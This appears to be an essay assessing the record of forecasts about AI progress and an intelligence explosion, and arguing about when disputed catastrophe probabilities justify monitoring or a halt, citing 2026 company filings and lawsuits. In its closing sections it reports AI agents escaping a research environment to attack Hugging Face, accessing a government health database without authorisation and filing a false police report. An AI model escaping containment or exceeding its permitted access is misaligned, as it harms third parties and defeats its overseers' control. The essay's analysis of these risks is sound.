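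Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the experts. The experts had been too hopeful about other technologies. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore have come from a general habit of expecting their own field to do well, which happened to be right for AI.

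Individual forecasters in both groups were also less accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow changes, which such a formula predicts well. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that judgement adds much to a trend line over two or three years.

Later forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics,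 such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did this in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He found that the heads of AI companies were among the few who had been too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they say will happen in six months takes six to eighteen months.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of "AI 2027", wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", which forecast how AI would develop over the next five years. Williams cites it, along with the superforecasters' 2.3%, as a sign that people who expect superintelligence have a better forecasting record than many of their critics.

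Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's post, "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions. Two events happened in late 2022, sooner than he had predicted. America restricted chip exports to China, which he had expected in mid-2024, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy, which he had expected in 2025. The rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is also an author of "AI 2027", so the praise comes from a colleague.

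The later scenario is the better test, because thousands of people read it before anyone knew how it would turn out. In it, AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true if, for example, a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2027 60% in total. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come later.

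AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario more than once. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

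The 65% figure averages the predictions by category, because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. That estimate excludes some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks that had gone so badly. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the result would be an unfair grade for the whole scenario, since a forecaster who may drop old misses will always seem to be improving. The August update also lists clear errors. The scenario had China merging its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which seems not to have happened, and public attention to AI had not risen in the survey chosen to measure it.

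*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside assessment, followed 53 of the scenario's predictions and counted 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only four were behind. The other 22 were either too early to test or just beginning to show signs of coming true. The success rate depends heavily on whether those 22 are counted, since leaving them out raises it to 27 out of 31, or 87%.

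The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and have since moved earlier. Newspapers reported the 2025 shift as a retreat, and the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says their coverage contained substantial errors. One milestone in the forecasts is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April. By August it was November 2027.

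Forecasters who respond to evidence can be expected to move their dates both earlier and later. A forecaster whose date only ever gets later, as Good's did, should have seen the pattern and allowed for it. But a median that moves two years in eight months is not precise. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose own date was 2032, had watched the authors drift towards that date before they "snapped back". The authors also disagree with one another. In August, Kokotajlo put a 90% probability on AI reaching the milestone by April 2030, while his co-author Eli Lifland put the same probability on October 2070 or earlier.

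METR's report on Anthropic then surprised all of them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by November AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this below 4%. Scored the same way as the superforecasters' predictions, that is a Brier score of at least 0.92. The comparison is a little harsh, because a gold medal is a public fact, while the 1.7 comes from an estimate whose main evidence outsiders can't see. Still, some of the people best known for expecting an intelligence explosion had underestimated the speed of AI research. They now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

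### Dates set by sceptics

Sceptics have been less willing to give dates, but Rodney Brooks is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about AI, driverless cars and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He has graded them every New Year since, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo was running something very close to this in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks conceded that the service had arrived about eight years early, but noted that people still helped the cars remotely.

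Dreyfus had mixed results too. He argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would soon stall, and they did. He also scorned chess programs, and one beat him in 1967.

Some sceptical forecasts have proved correct. No respondent to Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within ten years, and that period ended in September 2026 without a system that fits Bostrom's definition. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd, who shared that view, counts it as correct. The employment forecast matters because Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) named "true technological unemployment" as one sign that a singularity was approaching.

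Sceptics did worst on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the kind of progress that followed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus gave no number, but his words suggest he thought the chance was below 20%.

The sceptics did well at predicting how soon AI would change the wider world, but badly at predicting what it could do on a test or a well-defined problem. Driverless taxis fall somewhere between the two.

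### Choosing forecasts after the fact

Either side can support its case by choosing which forecasts to cite. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists failures such as Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. It includes forecasts that are still open but none that came true. If people made 200 forecasts and correctly gave each an 80% chance of coming true, about forty would still fail, and a list of only those forty would make accurate forecasters look unreliable.

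The archive also doesn't always follow its own rules. It marks Vinge's forecast as false because 2023 passed, but doesn't mention his limit of 2030. It counts a 1996 passage by Yudkowsky as a failed prediction for 2021, although the words it quotes contain no date and describe what would happen after AI reached human level.

A list of successes would mislead in the same way. If fifty people each publish a five-year scenario, and each has a 5% chance of looking prophetic through luck alone, there is a 92% chance ($1-0.95^{50}$) that at least one will. Readers will remember that one and forget the rest. Kokotajlo's 2021 post became famous largely because it had turned out well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of his skill than it would be if someone had picked him out in 2021. A small circle of well-informed people may also have expected much the same at the time, which would make him less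 unusual than he seems.

Published forecasts are also a biased sample, even before anyone compiles them into a list. AI Impacts found that people who publicly announce a date for human-level AI tend to name earlier years than similar people who answer surveys. People who think it is many decades away have less reason to publish a forecast.

The tournament avoided most of these problems because the organisers chose the participants and questions before anyone knew the answers, and then published everyone's scores.

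### Scoring capability and scoring an explosion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's first blog post, in 2007, argued that intelligence is powerful and implied that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Few people would have agreed at the time. The November 2026 proof, which others have independently verified, showed that the institute was right.

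But the statement had no deadline, so nobody could have refuted it by waiting. Its defenders could always have said that an AI *can* prove the hypothesis and hadn't yet. A mathematician could have refuted it by finding a counterexample to the hypothesis, since no mind can prove something false, but nobody would have learned anything about machines from that. Someone who had said in 2007 that there was a 20% chance of an AI proving the hypothesis by 2030 would have risked a bad score. Their Brier score would now be 0.64, against 0.98 for someone who had said 1%.

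The proof shows that anyone who said a machine would never do such a thing was wrong. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because a theorem, a medal or a benchmark score shows only what AI can do, and steady human research could have produced every one of those results.

Few forecasts of an intelligence explosion have reached their deadlines, and most of the recent ones are still open. Good's and one of Yudkowsky's have, and both were wrong. Yudkowsky's 2001 guess, quoted in the archive, was that a self-improving AI would go critical between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly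 wrong.

The next forecast to come due is Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticized the company for not making the prediction precise, proposed a testable version, and in late 2025 gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true.

"AI 2027" comes closest to an explosion forecast that people can check as events unfold, because it gives numbers for how much AI speeds up research. It predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Even if its numbers proved exactly right, they would not settle whether an explosion is coming, because handing research over to AI produces one fast year whether or not the feedback can sustain itself.

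To see whether accuracy on settled questions could show whose longer-range forecasts to trust, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AI as generally capable as people exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

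## Whether a disputed probability should guide decisions

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about an intelligence explosion before anyone knows whose long-range forecasts to trust. Defenders of the forecasts argue that preparation makes sense as long as the probability of a catastrophe isn't negligible, just as homeowners insure against fire although very few houses burn down. Williams thinks sceptics should accept something similar. He says that because they have no decisive argument against the forecasts, they have to allow that the forecasters may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

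How heavily it should weigh depends on what the decision would cost.

### When a measure is worth its cost

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss $L$ and has probability $p$ if nobody acts. A measure costs $c$ and would remove a fraction $f$ of the loss. People pay the cost in every case but benefit only if the catastrophe was coming, so on average the measure saves $pfL$. It pays if

$$p > \frac{c}{fL}$$

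If the loss is 100 and each measure would reduce it by a tenth, a measure costing 0.01, such as monitoring how fast AI is improving, is worth taking if the probability is above 0.1%. A measure costing 2, such as temporarily halting AI development, is worth taking only if the probability is above 20%.

Published estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, as the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Amodei didn't mean extinction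 specifically, but the table lists all the figures as estimates of the same loss.

| Cost of measure | Pays above | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | No | No | Yes |

Cheap monitoring therefore survives a wide disagreement about the risk, while the case for a halt depends on whose number is right.

The probability in the formula is the chance of a catastrophe, which is usually lower than the chance of an intelligence explosion. Someone who gives an explosion a 30% chance and thinks one in ten would be catastrophic should use 3%, plus the chance they give to a catastrophe without an explosion.

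People who agree on the probability can still disagree about a halt. A halt that removed half the loss instead of a tenth would be worthwhile if the probability were above 4%. If research moved to countries that ignored the halt, the halt might remove none of the loss, and no probability would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which would make $f$ negative.

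Monitoring prevents nothing unless people act on what they find. Suppose the probability is 2%, and a halt costs 2 and removes half the loss. Halting now would save 1 on average, so it isn't worth the cost. But suppose monitoring gives a timely warning of half of all catastrophes, and companies halt only when they get one. On average this saves

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times (50 - 2) = 0.48$$

for a monitoring cost of 0.01. False alarms would reduce the gain, since a 10% chance of an unnecessary halt costs about 0.2. A warning that comes too late is worth nothing, which is a serious problem if AI progress can speed up within months.

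### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such probabilities in calculations at all, partly because they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, especially if the restriction hurts some people much more than others. Banning the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, for example, would hurt the companies and users who rely on them. They don't mind academics making these forecasts, and think the forecasts may help companies.

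A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk from records of accidents involving similar drivers. Forecasters of AI risk have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these don't show how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers counting the deaths AI has caused so far. The count would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

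Theory helps researchers estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often much larger ones happen. Researchers have also used data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI would arrive, but those estimates are much less reliable than the asteroid ones and have no bearing on whether people would keep control.

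The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

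A good record on other questions doesn't settle who is right, since the tournament's most accurate forecasters were about as worried as its least accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even an enormous record might not reveal that someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If a one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, the second forecaster's 1% adds only 0.0001 to their Brier score for that question. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better score.

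The exaggeration is easier to detect than this suggests. A checker could ignore the overall score and look only at the events the cautious forecaster put at 1%. In this example their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about ten of 2,000 such events would happen instead of the expected twenty, enough to raise serious doubts. But the checker would have to assume that someone who exaggerates other small risks also exaggerates this one. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that nothing in the record resembles extinction by AI.

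### Doing nothing also assumes a number

The most common reply is that nobody can avoid relying on a probability. Suppose a measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it is acting as though the risk were lower than that, or as though the measure wouldn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgements themselves when they say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what would raise it.

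They still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so they discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk. One reason they give is that people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. Placing the burden this way is defensible for bans, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. It also gives little reason to oppose measures that restrict nobody, such as paying researchers to study how quickly AI is improving.

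A rough range is sometimes enough. If a measure is worth its cost at any probability above 1%, a government doesn't have to decide whether the probability is 3% or 12%. But the range of estimates in the tournament was too wide to settle even whether monitoring, the cheapest measure in the example, is worthwhile. Monitoring is worth its cost only if the probability is at least 0.1%, and the lowest quarter of superforecasters may have given estimates below that.

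People can also have good reason to prepare for an event before they have good reason to give it a probability. If astronomers detected an alien spacecraft due to reach Earth in twenty years, governments would surely prepare, even with no past visits to count and no theory of how aliens behave. Narayanan and Kapoor use aliens to make the opposite point, asking whether anyone would take seriously an unexplained forecast that aliens had an 80% chance of landing within ten years. It is reasonable both to prepare for the spacecraft and to dismiss the forecast, because only the astronomers have given evidence. For an intelligence explosion, the nearest equivalent to detecting the spacecraft is METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Nobody had that evidence in 2024, though it falls well short of showing that an explosion is coming.

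### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Philosophers use a modern variant called Pascal's mugging to show what can go wrong with this reasoning. An unarmed stranger asks you for £10 and threatens to use magic powers to torture a trillion people if you refuse. You think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he can do it. But a billionth of a trillion is a thousand, so refusing leads on average to the torture of a thousand people, and by strict calculation you should pay. If you still refuse, he can name a bigger number. Nearly everyone thinks paying would be a mistake, though philosophers disagree about why.

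The threshold formula is open to the same abuse, because $c/(fL)$ shrinks as the loss grows. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived. If that makes $L$ a trillion instead of 100, the formula favors a halt with $c = 2$ whenever the probability is above one in fifty billion, which nobody could tell from zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this way of reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community. Their criticism is fair when applied to anyone who says the stakes are so high that the probability hardly matters. It does not apply to Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is very likely. It also does not apply to someone who estimates the risk at 3% and counts only the people alive today, since insurers and engineers routinely deal with much smaller risks.

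Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about estimates of 1%, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths would justify drastic measures. Such measures could well be reasonable if good evidence supported the estimate, but they object that the evidence is missing. This problem differs from Pascal's mugging, in which the size of the loss makes evidence irrelevant.

One way to spot a Pascal's mugging is to divide the probability by a thousand and see whether the recommendation changes. If the loss is set at 100, even monitoring stops being worthwhile when the probability falls from 3% to 0.003%, so it matters whether the 3% was right. If the loss is set at a trillion, a halt is still worthwhile at 0.003%. But at those stakes, a tiny chance that the halt would itself lead to extinction also has a large effect on the result, and the calculation no longer clearly favors one choice.

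### Measures that don't depend on an explosion

Some measures are worth taking even if no catastrophe is coming. If a measure brings other benefits worth $b$, its threshold falls to $(c-b)/(fL)$. Suppose better computer security for hospitals and power stations costs 0.5 and prevents ordinary hacking that would have cost 0.6. It then pays for itself even if the probability of an AI catastrophe is zero.

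Narayanan and Kapoor have long favoured policies like this. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and offers an alternative to seeing it as a potential superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will develop the policy side of this view. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations can change will limit how fast society changes.

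Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they note that it includes some of the AI industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit round them. Kapoor and colleagues differ from both in how they approach medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Sceptics often stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They also want society to become better able to cope with AI harms that nobody managed to prevent, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence.

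They doubt that an explosion is near, but they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it. They plan to test AI repeatedly on long, messy research projects, because most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Such testing is part of the monitoring that people who expect an explosion have asked for.

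Smith, who writes about economics, has come to doubt that safety debates should center on an intelligence explosion. Almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. Events in 2026 gave good reason to widen the debate to include harm that doesn't require superintelligence. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, in July hundreds of AI agents that should have been confined to OpenAI's research environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days.

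Both sides could accept several measures. AI companies could report how much of their research AI does, as Chan and colleagues proposed, and disclose incidents promptly. They could also contain experimental models more securely and let outsiders test them on open-ended research. Governments could help hospitals and utilities protect their computers. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two might support all this and still think it hopelessly inadequate, because institutions take years to reform and a superintelligence might get past the new defences.

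Preparing to slow AI down is harder to agree on, but it requires less sacrifice than slowing it down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for work on ways to slow down, and Kapoor and colleagues grant that slower change can provide valuable time. But even a voluntary slowdown has legal risks. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.

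### A safety threshold met in advance

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met this threshold, a judgment based on the progress it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has revised it several times since the first version (Anthropic, 2023).

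*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if its AI progresses as much in one year as it would have in two at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. It is enough for the company to "observe or expect" the doubling. A model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold, but Anthropic doesn't think it is close to having one. The day before the filing, it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which was about future models.

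Anthropic has a good reason to act on a forecast, because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that caused it. The company admitted on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The observed figures were also close to the threshold of a factor of two. In August, Anthropic put its acceleration below that level, and METR calculated that the company's private figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

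This is a low standard of evidence, but a false alarm would do little harm. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and examine its models more systematically. Most of these precautions would be useful even if the acceleration never comes. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

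Outsiders can't check the forecast, however. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't include the names of the future models, an estimate of how much faster they will make progress, or a date. Anthropic also had METR remove forecasts about future models from its public assessment. A company can reasonably take easy precautions based on private forecasts, but a government that wanted to impose burdensome restrictions on everyone would need forecasts that other people could examine.

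### A lawsuit built on warnings

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for a much more expensive measure, an order stopping Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying more capable systems. They also want to bar AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They are suing under California's unfair competition law and claim that recursive self-improvement is among the practices that violate it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that, as of 13 November, no court had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response.

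Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) combines reports of what AI agents have done with warnings from the people who run the companies. The reported incidents include the July attack, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. For the warnings, the nonprofits quote Amodei's estimate of 25%, Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Sam Altman's 2015 statement that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".

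The incidents are evidence that companies can't reliably contain the systems they already have. On their own, the incidents support better containment and monitoring more strongly than a halt to all progress. The nonprofits rely much more on the warnings to support their larger claim, that AI will start improving itself in a way nobody can control.

Amodei's 25% is above the 20% threshold in the earlier example, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies. He didn't specify what would count as going "really, really badly", and his position as chief executive doesn't make the figure more than a guess. The nonprofits also cite Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company acknowledges an "existential risk to humanity", as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports. Companies list possible disasters in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors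 sue, so the phrase shows that Anthropic considers the risk possible, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

The companies can't easily dismiss as absurd a danger that their own leaders have warned about. That may help the nonprofits in court, but it doesn't make the leaders' probabilities more accurate. The nonprofits say that independent experts support the warnings, but the experts' median probability in the 2022 tournament was 3%. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and a halt as a loss of 2, that probability would justify a halt only if it removed at least two-thirds of the expected loss.

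In most civil cases, plaintiffs have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. The nonprofits could meet this standard without proving that a catastrophe is more likely than not. They could convince a judge that the companies are exposing the public to a 3% risk, but they would have to give the judge a reason to believe that figure. The judge would then have to decide whether the law forbids exposing the public to such a risk and whether a halt is the right remedy.

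The California Attorney General has sued OpenAI over the July attack in a narrower case under the same unfair competition law, seeking civil penalties and an injunction. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The state has to prove what OpenAI knew and did, which it can do from records and witnesses without forecasting superintelligence.
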